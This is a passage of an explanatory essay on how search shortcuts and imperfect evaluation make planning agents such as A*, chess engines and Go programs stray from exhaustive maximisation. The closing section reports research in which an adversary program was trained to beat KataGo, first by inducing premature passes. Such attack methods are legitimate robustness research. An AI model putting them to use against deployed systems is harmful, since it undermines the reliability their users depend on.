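A* examined every place here, so the estimates saved no work. If the estimate at A had been 4, A's score would have been 5, and A* would have gone from S to B to G without examining A. If every estimate is 0, A* examines places in order of their cost from the start, which the University of Washington's *CSE 473 Informed Search* (2023) calls uniform-cost search. Hart and colleagues also proved, under a further assumption about the estimates, that no method with the same information can guarantee a lowest-cost route while examining fewer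 places than A*.

### Why A* returns a cheapest route

The guarantee requires an admissible estimate, meaning one that never exceeds the true remaining cost. The estimates on the small map are admissible because the true remaining costs are 5 at A and 1 at B. For road distances, Hart and colleagues suggest the straight-line distance to the destination, since no road can be shorter than that. In an example from *Forward Planning*, a robot that still has to fetch someone a coffee needs at least enough steps to reach the coffee shop, plus three more to pick up the coffee, go to the office and hand it over.

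Let C be the cost of a cheapest route. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose any cheapest route. Until A* stops, some place on this route is on the list with its correct cost so far, meaning the lowest possible one. To find it, go along the route to the last place that A* has examined at its correct cost. Examining that place gave the next one its correct cost too, and the next one must still be on the list, or it would itself be the last.
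2. The score of this waiting place is its correct cost so far plus an estimate that is no higher than the true remaining cost. Its score is therefore at most C.
3. The estimate at the goal is 0, so the goal's score is the full cost of the route found to it. If that route costs more than C, the waiting place has a lower score and A* examines it first.
4. A* therefore can't stop with a route that costs more than C. It does stop eventually if every road costs at least some fixed amount, because then only a limited number of routes cost C or less.

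On the small map, A* can't stop with the route that totals 6 because it has yet to explore B, which has a lower score of 4.

The proof does not require the estimates to be accurate. The estimate at A was 0 when the true cost was 5, and the only effect was that A* examined a place it could have skipped. A* with an admissible estimate is therefore a choice-preserving shortcut, as is alpha-beta pruning in chess programs. Someone who knows the map and the goal can predict that the agent's route will cost 4 without knowing its estimates.

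Predicting the route itself can be harder. Suppose the road from A to G cost 3 instead of 5, so that both routes cost 4. With the original estimates, A* examines A first and finds G at a cost of 4. B also has a score of 4, but A* breaks ties in favor of the goal, so it returns the route through A. With estimates of 3 at A and 0 at B, which are also admissible, it examines B first and returns the route through B. If a software update changed the estimates in this way, an observer might see the agent switch routes and suspect that its goal had changed, although its goal and costs were the same.

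Even the rule for breaking ties can change which plan is chosen. In *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) break ties using a fixed order of all the states, so that the same search always runs the same way.

### Weighted A* and greedy search

A* can need a great deal of time and memory, and its guarantee concerns only the route it returns. If the world carries on during the search, a cheapest route may arrive too late to be of use, like the winning bids of the thorough auction program. Weighted A* often finishes sooner by multiplying the estimate by a number w greater than 1:

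score(n) = c(n) + w × h(n)

Enlarging the estimate makes the search favour places that look close to the goal. Greedy best-first search goes further and uses the estimate alone as the score. In *Beyond Single-Step Updates*, Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg (2025) weight the score by shrinking the cost so far instead of enlarging the estimate. Reducing that cost to zero gives greedy search.

On the small map, the result depends on whether the search examines B before it accepts the route through A:

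| Method | Score of B | Score of G when reached through A | Route returned | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 4 | 6 | through B | 4 |
| weighted A*, w = 2 | 5 | 6 | through B | 4 |
| weighted A*, w = 4 | 7 | 6 | through A | 6 |
| greedy search | 1 | 0 | through A | 6 |

With weight w, weighted A* gives B a score of 3 + w. If w is below 3, this score is less than 6, so the search examines B and finds the shorter route. If w is above 3, the search returns the route through A. It does the same when w is exactly 3, because the scores tie and the tie-breaking rule favours the goal.

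With w = 2, weighted A* chose the same route as an exhaustive maximiser, but it is still a choice-changing shortcut because it can choose a worse route on another map. If the road from A to G had length 3.5, the route through A would have length 4.5. The search would accept that route before examining B, whose score is 5, and so miss the route through B, which has length 4. An agent that has taken the best route on every map so far may therefore be using either method.

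If the estimate is admissible, weighted A* never returns a route that costs more than w × C, where C is the cost of the cheapest route. This follows from the same proof. The waiting place on the cheapest route has a score of at most its correct cost so far plus w times the true remaining cost. That total is at most w × C, so the search examines this place before it accepts any route above that limit. With w = 4 on the small map, the limit was 16 and the returned route cost 6.

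Greedy search does not guarantee a route within any fixed multiple of the lowest cost. If the road from A to G cost 5,000, the estimates of 0 at A and 1 at B would still be admissible. Greedy search would still go through A, for a total cost of 5,001. Weighted A* with w = 4 would give B a score of 7 and find the route that costs 4. Knowing the goal lets us predict that the greedy agent will look for a route to G, but it doesn't let us put an upper limit on that route's cost.

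Futuhi and Sturtevant prove a limit on the extra cost of a route, based on the actual errors in the estimates. If A* can examine places again when it finds a lower-cost way to them, the extra cost of its route is at most the largest overestimate at any place on a lowest-cost route. The limit also applies to weighted A*, which is A* with an inflated estimate. With w = 4, the inflated estimate at B is 4 and the true remaining cost is 1, so the agent's route can cost at most 3 more than necessary. It actually costs 2 more. With w = 3, the limit is 2, and the route costs exactly 2 more than necessary.

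This result also shows that an estimate can break the rule in places without changing the chosen route. An estimate of 100 at A would be far too high, but A isn't on the shortest route, so A* would examine B and find the route of length 4 without ever examining A.

### Acting before the search is complete

A* uses its estimates only to decide what to examine next, and it finds a complete route before the agent moves. Many agents instead look a few steps ahead, estimate the rest with an evaluation function, take one action and then repeat. For these agents, an error in the estimate can directly change the action.

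The standard limits on the damage apply to discounted problems, where each later step counts for less. If the discount factor g is 0.9, a reward counts for 90% of its value one step from now, 81% two steps from now, and so on. Let e be the largest error of the evaluation function, in either direction, over all states. An agent that looks one step ahead and takes the action that seems best then loses at most

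2ge / (1 − g)

in total, compared with an agent that always acts optimally. With g = 0.9 and e = 1, this is 1.8 / 0.1 = 18.

The factor of 2 is there because two errors can add up. The evaluation function may overestimate the state after the chosen action by e and underestimate the state after the best action by e. Both states are one step away, so the errors are discounted by g, and the agent can lose up to 2ge in a single decision. If it loses this much at every step, the total is 2ge × (1 + g + g² + …) = 2ge / (1 − g).

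Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved this limit. It improves by a factor of g on one that the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas had published in 1987, which would give 20 here. For an agent that looks n steps ahead, Bertsekas (2022), in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives

2gⁿe / (1 − g)

which agrees with Singh and Yee when n is 1. With five steps of look-ahead, the limit in the example falls from 18 to about 11.8. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that looking n steps ahead is the same as looking one step ahead with a better evaluation function, one that works out the next n − 1 steps exactly before it uses the original estimate. The errors then lie n steps away, so discounting shrinks them n times.

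These limits can be too loose to predict much. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, then with g = 0.9 even a perfect agent collects at most 10 in total, so any agent meets a guarantee that the loss is at most 18, or 11.8. Bringing the limit below 10 takes seven steps of look-ahead, and bringing it below 1 takes 29. With 10 actions available at each step, a complete search 29 steps deep would cover 10²⁹ plans.

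A small example comes close to the limit of 18. A robot is standing in a garage that charges 1.79 a day, and it can move to a free parking space and stay there for good. The correct value of both places is 0, because the robot can leave the garage before it pays anything. But its evaluation function rates the garage at 1 and the free space at −1. With g = 0.9, one step of look-ahead gives:

- staying: −1.79 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.89
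- leaving: 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.90

The robot stays. The next day it makes the same comparison and stays again, and its total loss is 1.79 / (1 − 0.9) = 17.9. Anyone who knew the robot wanted to avoid fees would have predicted that it would leave on the first day. The robot knows the fee exactly, but each day it overestimates what the garage will be worth from the next day on.

Looking two steps ahead solves the problem. The best plan that begins by staying now scores −2.59, because it includes a second day's fee, while leaving scores −0.81. The robot leaves at once and loses nothing, although the two-step limit allows a loss of up to 16.2. One step of look-ahead would also have been enough with a slightly better evaluation function. If the function had rated the two places at 0.99 and −0.99, leaving would have scored higher than staying.

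Bertsekas makes the same point in general terms in his slides, where he calls the limits "overly conservative" when the evaluation function is already close to correct. In a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, the agent acts optimally once the largest error is small enough, because the errors can no longer make a worse action rank above a better one. He notes in the 2024 paper that a long enough look-ahead also gives optimal actions in such problems, however bad the evaluation function is. An approximate evaluation function can therefore lead to the same behaviour as a perfect one, but knowing this in advance requires knowing how much better the best action is than the second-best.

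It's also hard to know e, because measuring it directly would require the correct values, and an agent that had those would not need an approximation. Singh and Yee point to a substitute the agent can compute. The agent updates every state's value once, by looking one step ahead, and notes the largest change. Then e is at most that change divided by 1 − g.

Singh and Yee also warn that an agent with a small loss can still fail to reach its goal. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away. With g = 0.9, this reward is worth about 0.005 at the start, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses only 0.005. An observer told that the agent is within 0.01 of optimal might wrongly expect it to arrive.

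### Estimates from neural networks

For puzzles such as the Rubik's Cube, programmers traditionally designed admissible estimates by hand or computed them from a simplified version of the puzzle. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to produce the estimates, often giving up the guarantee of finding a shortest solution.

DeepCubeA, a system from 2019, learned to estimate how many moves a scrambled cube is from its solution, and uses this estimate in a weighted A* search. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) explains that the learned estimate can be too high and that the weighting favours longer solutions. However, Hadar and colleagues write that learned estimates often lead to optimal or near-optimal solutions in practice. A user can reasonably expect a short solution from such a system, but has no proof that any particular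 solution is the shortest.

DeepCubeA's training updates the estimated cost of reaching the goal from a scrambled state by looking at the neighbouring states. For each neighbour, it adds the cost of the move there to the neighbour's own estimate, and the lowest total becomes the new target. Only the cost of the move is certain, so errors in the neighbours' estimates carry over. Hadar and colleagues instead run a short search from the state and use the lowest total at the edge of that search. In one of their examples, the best neighbour has an estimate of 5, so DeepCubeA's method sets the target at 6. The short search finds the goal three moves away and correctly sets the target at 3. Hadar and colleagues report faster and more reliable searches on several kinds of problem, though the estimates are still not guaranteed to be admissible.

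Futuhi and Sturtevant try to remove overestimates during training. They start from pattern databases, which store exact solution lengths for a simplified puzzle. One database covers only the eight corners of the Rubik's Cube, which reduces about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states to about 88 million. Its stored lengths never exceed the length of a full solution, because any solution of the whole cube also solves the corners. The researchers trained networks to reproduce these databases, with an extra penalty for overestimates. The networks overestimated in about one case in a million, and learned the corner database perfectly.

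Such a low error rate doesn't guarantee that a given solution is the shortest, since one of the rare overestimates could lie on the shortest solution. But by Futuhi and Sturtevant's theorem, the size of the overestimate limits how much longer the returned solution can be. If no estimate along a shortest solution is more than one move too high, A* returns a solution at most one move longer than the shortest.

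Le and Ngo (2026), in *AAC*, keep the full guarantee by using training only to select a few landmarks on a map. Their method stores the exact distances between these landmarks and every other place. If a landmark is 10 km from the agent and 25 km from the destination, the agent must be at least 15 km from the destination, since otherwise the route from the landmark through the agent's position would reach the destination in under 25 km. Each landmark gives an admissible estimate this way, and the highest of these estimates is also admissible. If the training selects landmarks badly, the search takes longer, but the agent still gets a shortest route.

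The guarantee assumes that the stored distances are exact. Computers round numbers, and a rounded estimate could be slightly too high, so Le and Ngo subtract a tiny allowance from each estimate.

The tests covered six road networks and two artificial maps, in 19 combinations of map and memory size. In all 19, A* examined fewer places with the new method's landmarks than with a standard selection that spreads landmarks as far apart as possible, by 1.9% to 22.7%. A simpler method, which adds one landmark at a time according to how much it improves the estimates for typical journeys, also beat the standard selection every time, and the new method did better than it in only 4 of the 19. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing landmarks to suit the journeys people make. The new method's advantage is that it can be part of a larger system that learns road costs at the same time.

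## Chess programs: limited look-ahead and approximate scoring

A chess program has a simple goal and an exact model of what each move does to the board, so when it plays differently from an exhaustive maximiser, the cause is mostly its planning. Planning is harder in chess than in route finding because an opponent makes every other move and tries to get the opposite result. Chess also has far too many possible lines of play to search to the end, so programs stop early and estimate how good the resulting positions are. For positions with only a few pieces left, however, computers have worked out perfect play, so researchers can count how often a program falls short of it.

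### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Suppose a win has a utility of 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Minimax starts from the ends of the game and works backwards. On the program's turn, a position has the value of the best position the program can move to. On the opponent's turn, a position has the value of the worst position for the program that the opponent can move to. The program then plays the move that leads to the position with the highest value.

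Minimax is an exhaustive maximiser that assumes its opponent will always reply perfectly, and this assumption can change its choice. Suppose one move draws for certain, while another wins unless the opponent finds a single difficult reply, in which case it loses. Against an opponent who misses the reply 80% of the time, the risky move has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and the safe move has 0. Minimax still plays the safe move because it assumes the opponent will find the reply. Someone who knew the program's goal but not this assumption could wrongly predict the risky move.

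Alpha-beta pruning gives the same value as minimax with much less work. Suppose White can play A or B, and high scores are good for White. Black's two replies to A lead to scores of 3 and 5, so Black would choose the reply that leads to 3, and A is worth 3. The first reply to B that the program examines leads to a score of 2. B can't be worth more than 2, because Black can choose that reply. White would therefore choose A whatever Black's other replies to B lead to, so the program doesn't examine them.

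A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, according to Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*. Looking six half-moves ahead, or three moves by each player, therefore leads to 35⁶ final positions, about 1.8 billion. The computer scientist Donald Knuth worked out how few of them alpha-beta needs in the best case. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) gives his formula for b moves in each position and a depth of n half-moves:

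b^⌊n/2⌋ + b^⌈n/2⌉ − 1

The brackets round n/2 down and up. With 35 moves per position and a depth of 6, the formula gives 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749. At a million positions a second, the full search would take about half an hour and the pruned search less than a tenth of a second.

Each term is the number of final positions the program needs to prove one of two things. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, it needs one good White move at each turn but every Black reply, which makes 35³ final positions. To prove that White can't get more, it needs every White move but only one good Black reply to each, which makes another 35³. The two sets have one position in common.

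The best case requires the program to examine the best move first in every position. The program can only guess which move that is. A bad order can remove the saving entirely, but the order doesn't change the value the program finds.

Alpha-beta is only guaranteed to choose the same move as an exhaustive search to the same depth. A search of six half-moves rarely reaches the end of a game, so the program uses an evaluation function to score the positions where the search stops. Traditionally, this function counts the pieces and adjusts for things like control of the centre. The chosen move is the best by that score, but it may still lose the game.

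### The horizon effect

A program that counts pieces at a fixed depth may stop in the middle of an exchange. If its queen takes a defended rook on the last half-move, the count shows a gain of a rook, although the opponent can take the queen next. Most programs therefore add a quiescence search, which follows further captures until none are worth making.

Quiescence search solves only part of the problem. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) describes the horizon effect, an error that arises from the way the evaluation function interacts with the rule for stopping the search. Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), contains the classic example.

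A black pawn is attacking White's bishop on a4, and White can't save it. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black traps it by pushing a pawn to c4. The program looks three half-moves ahead and then follows captures. When it examines the retreat, the pawn push falls within the three half-moves, and the capture search finds the loss.

The program then examines 1.e5, which offers a pawn and attacks a knight. After 1...dxe5 2.Bb3, the search reaches its limit of three half-moves. Black can still trap the bishop by pushing the pawn to c4, but the quiescence search leaves this move out because it isn't a capture. The program therefore counts White as having saved the bishop and lost only a pawn.

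The threat remains on the next turn. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 magazine article, continues the line with 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3. White has now also given up a rook for a bishop, and will still lose the bishop on b3. Berliner had seen programs play like this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

Friedel also shows a position in which Black wins easily by giving up a doomed rook. Many programs of the time instead tried to save it with 1...f6 2.Bxf6 e5 3.Bxe5 d4 4.Bxd4 c3 5.Bxc3. Black loses four pawns this way, and the game is a draw.

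Someone who knows how the program plans can predict these moves, but the goal of winning is not enough to predict them. Friedel used such knowledge to save a lost game against a popular 1983 chess computer. Playing White, he could capture a knight at once, but would then lose to the advance of Black's king. He moved his own king away from the knight instead. When the computer examined its winning king move, its search now reached the capture of the knight, so it gave up a pawn to delay the capture beyond its search horizon. Two moves later it gave up another pawn for the same reason, and the game ended in a draw.

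Berliner also described the reverse error, in which a program takes a gain too soon. In his example, White can win a knight for a pawn by advancing the pawn immediately. If White first made two quiet bishop moves, Black could not stop the pawn from becoming a queen. A program that searches only three half-moves ahead finds just the smaller gain and takes it, much as the one-step paperclip machine makes ten paperclips instead of fitting the upgrade.

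Some early programs tried to avoid such errors by searching their preferred line two half-moves further. This reveals threats that take one more move to carry out but misses slower ones, and Berliner argued that extending the search could never be an adequate cure. In practice, greater depth and better search rules have made these errors hard to exploit. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* describes tricking today's programs in this way as "almost impossible".

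### Null-move pruning

Until the mid-1970s, most chess programs examined only moves that looked plausible. According to *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008), these programs then began losing to ones that examined every move to a depth of at least five half-moves. Exhaustive programs dominated until the early 1990s, when a less risky way of skipping moves appeared.

A null move is a pass. Suppose the program is checking whether a position with White to move is so good for White that Black would have avoided it. The program lets White pass and then searches Black's replies to a smaller depth than usual. If White still does well enough, the program assumes that some real move would do at least as well and stops examining the position.

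The assumption fails in zugzwang, a position where every legal move harms the player making it. Suppose White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, while Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. Each king guards its own pawn and attacks the other, and the pawns block each other. With White to move, White's king has to leave its pawn, and Black takes the pawn and wins. If White could pass, Black's king would have to leave instead and White would win, so the null-move test rates a lost position as a won one.

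Positions like this are rare while many pieces remain, and programs usually turn off null-move pruning when a player has only a king and pawns. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, zugzwang matters more in Othello, where programs omit null moves or use them differently.

Null-move pruning can also miss threats because its test search is shallower. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu shortened the standard method's test search by one, two or three half-moves and compared each variant with their own "verified" version. When the test suggests stopping, the verified version continues searching at a slightly reduced depth to check. If the check shows that passing was better than every real move, the program searches the position again at full depth.

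| Method | Positions examined in 138 puzzles | Puzzles solved | Mates in four found, of 434 | Mates in five found, of 353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard, shortened by 1 | 11.0 billion | 71 | 433 | 347 |
| standard, shortened by 2 | 1.9 billion | 66 | 385 | 292 |
| standard, shortened by 3 | 0.9 billion | 65 | 379 | 286 |
| verified, shortened by 3 | 1.4 billion | 71 | 431 | 340 |

The puzzle columns are for searches ten half-moves deep. The mates in four show fairly directly how often the shortcut changes the result. A mate in four takes seven half-moves and the programs searched eight for these, so a complete search would have found all 434. The standard method with a reduction of 2, the usual setting at the time, missed 49.

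Programs that take this kind of risk have still won more games. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu note that programs using null moves or similar shortcuts had won every world computer championship since 1992. The time they save lets them search deeper, and the extra depth corrects more errors than the shortcuts cause. The quick bidding program in the stamp auctions had the same advantage over the thorough one. The verified version examined fewer positions than the usual setting and missed less, and it scored 68.5 out of 100 against that setting with an hour per game.

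### Errors in the score and in the choice of what to search

An evaluation function can also misjudge a position in which nothing dramatic is about to happen. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, measured this in version 13 of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. For large samples of positions ten half-moves into the game, they compared Stockfish's immediate score with the result of a search 20 half-moves deep. Some losing positions had higher immediate scores than some winning ones, especially among positions that arose from strong play.

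Leela Chess Zero, another leading program, uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of alpha-beta. Its neural network produces a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which estimates the result of the game. The search repeatedly follows a path from the current position to a new one, evaluates the new position and updates the average value of every position along the path. In the standard version, called UCT, it selects the move with the highest

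average value + c × √(log n / m)

where n is the number of visits to the current position and m is the number of visits to the position after the move. The second term favours moves that the search has neglected, and c sets how strongly. Leela also takes the network's probabilities into account, so it spends more time on moves its policy favours.

This saves a lot of work, but the program may then spend little of its search on a winning move. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela on a puzzle with a long forced checkmate. Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the mate, spending 92.5% of the search on one wrong move and only 7.4% on the winning one. The policy had given the wrong move about twice the probability of the winning move, and the winning line includes a sacrifice that looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate.

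### When deeper search makes choices worse

Researchers usually expect a longer search to improve a program's choices. In the early 1980s, Donald Beal and Dana Nau found artificial games in which deeper minimax searches led to worse choices, an effect known as look-ahead pathology.

Minimax can amplify evaluation errors. Suppose an evaluation function mislabels 10% of positions, calling wins losses or losses wins, and its errors are independent. If the program is to move in a position where all ten moves lose, evaluating the position directly gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Looking one move ahead and taking the highest score gives the wrong answer whenever at least one of the ten evaluations is wrong, which happens 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time. Looking ahead helps if exactly one of the ten moves wins, because the program then wrongly judges the position lost only about 4% of the time.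 Whether it helps overall depends on how common each kind of position is and how the errors change with depth.

In real chess, a position usually resembles those one move away, so positions aren't independent. Nguyen and Ramanujan summarise a 2010 analysis in which Nau and colleagues found that pathology was strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluation function with few possible scores. Pathology was not widespread in real games, though they found it in certain parts of chess.

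Nguyen and Ramanujan then asked whether Monte Carlo tree search could have the same problem. They invented games in which every position is a win for one side, and controlled the critical rate, which is the share of alternative moves that lose a winning position. At a rate of 0, every move by the winning player keeps the win, while at a rate of 1, only one move does.

They proved that with a critical rate of 1, more search can make UCT's choices worse even if it evaluates every position perfectly. A version with two moves per position shows why. The table gives the share of positions that are wins for the program, counting from the position after each of its two possible first moves.

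| Further half-moves | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

A program that looked one half-move ahead would always choose correctly. UCT averages all the positions it visits, and the difference between the two moves halves with each further half-move. If the search spreads its visits evenly, the deep positions eventually dominate the averages and the two moves get almost the same score. Minimax would leave out most of these positions, because they follow mistakes a perfect player would not make.

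The proof assumes a very large c, which forces the search to spread out. In the experiments, which used evaluations modelled on Stockfish's, the effect also appeared at much lower values of c. The researchers ran UCT on 500 games for each combination of settings, with searches of 10 to 100,000 steps. With a critical rate of 1, longer searches led to worse choices at every setting they tried. With a rate of 0.9, the effect was clearest when each position had many moves and c was large, and with 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax with alpha-beta pruning also showed the effect, particularly at rates of 0.7 and above.

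Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated a critical rate above 0.9 in 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled, so extra thinking time isn't guaranteed to bring a program closer to the exhaustive maximiser. This doesn't show that chess programs generally get worse with more time, because neighbouring positions resemble each other much less in the invented games than in real chess.

### Endgame tablebases

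An endgame tablebase lists the result of perfect play for every position with a given set of pieces, along with the moves that achieve it. Its makers work backwards from the finished positions. For these positions, a tablebase does what an exhaustive maximiser would do in the full game. Free tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* on the chess site Lichess.

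Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test Leela in three- and four-piece endgames. They included only positions where a wrong move could change the result. They defined a mistake as a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that only delayed a win counted as correct. They compared a weak network from early in training with a strong one, and tested each both with a search of 400 simulations and without search, playing the move its policy gave the highest probability.

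The six four-piece endgames contained 20.6 million positions in total, with these numbers of mistakes:

| Network | No search | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| weak | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

With search, the strong network made about one mistake in 29,000 positions, and it made none in the three-piece endgames. The weak network with search made more mistakes than the strong network without it, so better training removed more mistakes than this amount of search did.

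Longer searches removed most of the remaining mistakes in some endgames. With a king and pawn on each side, the strong network's error rate in winning positions was 0.44% without search, 0.010% with 400 simulations and 0.0015% with 1,600. The errors that remained after a search were in positions far from the end of the game. In king and queen against king and rook, even 400 simulations corrected every mistake in positions close to checkmate.

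In a few positions, however, a short search replaced a correct move with a mistake. In one, the policy gave a winning king move a slightly higher probability than one that only drew, but the value estimate was slightly higher for the drawing move, so a short search chose that move. In another, the policy chose a winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that drew. The search switched permanently to the pawn move only after about 2,700 simulations.

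Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, extended the comparison to Stockfish and to samples of five-piece positions. They set both programs to a rating of 2850, about the level of the best human players. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela made mistakes in 1.32% and 1.07%. In four of the endgames, the researchers also had the programs search up to 400 positions, and both made far fewer mistakes.

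*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) notes that even top human players sometimes go wrong in simple endgames like these, so an error rate of one in 29,000 is very low. But most chess positions have far more than four pieces, and no tablebase covers them. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) points out that when programs like Leela play whole games against themselves, both White and Black win some. Perfect players would get the same result every time, so the programs must be making mistakes.

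### Playing without search

A network can also play whole games well without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes a network of 270 million parameters trained to imitate Stockfish's scores for individual moves. The training set contained 15 billion scores from 10 million games, and one Stockfish process would need about 8,900 days to produce those scores. The network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

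In later and parallel work, researchers trained networks directly for strong play. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents a network that finds the only drawing move in a fortress, a position the weaker side can hold indefinitely because the stronger side can't break through. Such positions are hard for programs that rely on counting pieces. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy. BT4 won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100.

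These networks choose a move without comparing an explicit list of future positions, although researchers have found look-ahead inside some of them. Much of the computation happened earlier. Stockfish searched ahead to produce the training scores that Ruoss and colleagues' network learned to reproduce. In positions like those it trained on, predicting that the network will play winning moves works well, for the same reason it does with the Pong player that repeats whatever won before.

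Programs that search are still stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. These ratings come from games between computers, so the gap between them and the 2895 rating on Lichess doesn't measure how much search adds.

### Slow wins

A strong program in a winning position sometimes makes moves that seem to have no purpose. It may move its queen back and forth, or ignore a checkmate in two and win 30 moves later. A human observer may think the program has lost track of its goal.

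If every win has a utility of 1, a checkmate in two and a checkmate in 30 are equally good. An exhaustive maximiser could choose either, so choosing the slow win isn't a departure from exhaustive maximisation. Haque and colleagues count such moves as correct for the same reason. Predicting quick wins requires a goal that rewards them. If each move of delay reduced a win's value by 1%, a win in three moves would be worth 0.97 and a win in 30 about 0.74, and choosing the slower one would be a departure. Leela's developers have since added an output that predicts how many moves remain in the game, which a search can use to favour shorter wins.

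A program can't delay forever, though. Under the 50-move rule, a player can claim a draw if 50 moves by each side have passed without a capture or a pawn move. With the pieces on the same squares, a queen move that is harmless after ten such moves may turn a win into a draw after 49. A description of the world state must therefore include the move count to distinguish a harmless delay from a mistake. Haque and colleagues suggest measuring how often Leela would run into this rule.

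### Superhuman play and style

A weaker program's habits often predict its moves better than its goal does. Berliner gives an endgame that White wins by bringing the king around the side of the board to attack Black's pawns. He expected all programs of 1974 to move the king towards the centre instead, because their evaluation functions rewarded a central king. Once the king had reached the highest-scoring square, the program would have to move it to a slightly lower-scoring one, and would make no progress.

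The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a similar case, in which a programmer complained that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could expect to gain time by chasing the queen. But nothing in the program stated such a goal. The early queen moves resulted from how its other rules interacted.

Someone who mistook the habit for the program's goal would make bad predictions in other positions. A program built to win would play a forced checkmate if its search found one, even with the queen still on its starting square.

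Yudkowsky argues that descriptions of this kind stop working once a player is strong enough. Arbital's entry on consequentialist cognition says a weak program might be described as one that "tries to grab control of the center", whether or not this wins. As play improves well past the human level, observers can no longer find a description that takes precedence over "it makes the moves that will win the game later". The entry calls such play instrumentally efficient.

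In a comment below the entry, a reader imagines two superhuman programs, UberTal and UberPetrosian, named after a world champion famous for daring attacks and another famous for his nearly impenetrable defence. A human expert who can't beat either program might still be able to tell reliably which one is playing, and the reader asks whether this would contradict the claim.

Whether a playing style contradicts the claim depends on whether it ever leads to a worse result. If a position has five winning moves, UberTal can always choose the most aggressive and UberPetrosian the safest, and both win. An expert could recognise them easily, but the claim would still be true because neither puts style ahead of winning. Their styles would work like the tie-breaking rules in A*, which can change the route without making it longer. The claim would be false if UberTal sometimes chose an attack that only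 drew over a quiet move that won, because its preference for attacking would then predict a move that its goal of winning would not.

The endgame tests show that strong programs can make mistakes that follow a pattern when they don't search. In an endgame where White had a king, queen and rook against a king and pawn, Sadmine and colleagues found that Stockfish gave up the win in only 0.26% of winning positions. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of those mistakes, compared with 57.5% of the positions Stockfish played correctly. Stockfish and Leela also had different weaknesses. In four-piece endgames, Leela made fewer mistakes in every type of drawn position, while Stockfish did better in several types of winning ones.

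In the four endgames where the researchers added search, the gap between the two programs narrowed. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that habits that worsen results fade as play improves, although it covers only a small part of chess and two programs at limited strength. It provides little evidence about UberTal and UberPetrosian, because a count of mistakes leaves out differences in style that don't worsen results. A direct test would give experts unlabelled games between the strongest programs and ask them to identify the players, then use tablebases to check whether the moves that revealed the players' identities ever changed a result.

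## Go programs and best-of-n selection: errors in the score

Leela's error rate of one mistake in 29,000 chess positions is an average that gives every position in six endgames equal weight. An opponent who can steer the game towards positions a program misjudges may beat it most of the time, even if those positions are usually rare, as researchers have shown in Go. A system can also steer itself towards errors, because when it compares many options by an imperfect score and takes the highest, it tends to pick one that the score overrates.

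In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Like Leela, it combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network, and it learned by playing against itself. Its developers measure search in "visits" per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

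### The encirclement attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the corrected program and got a different attack.

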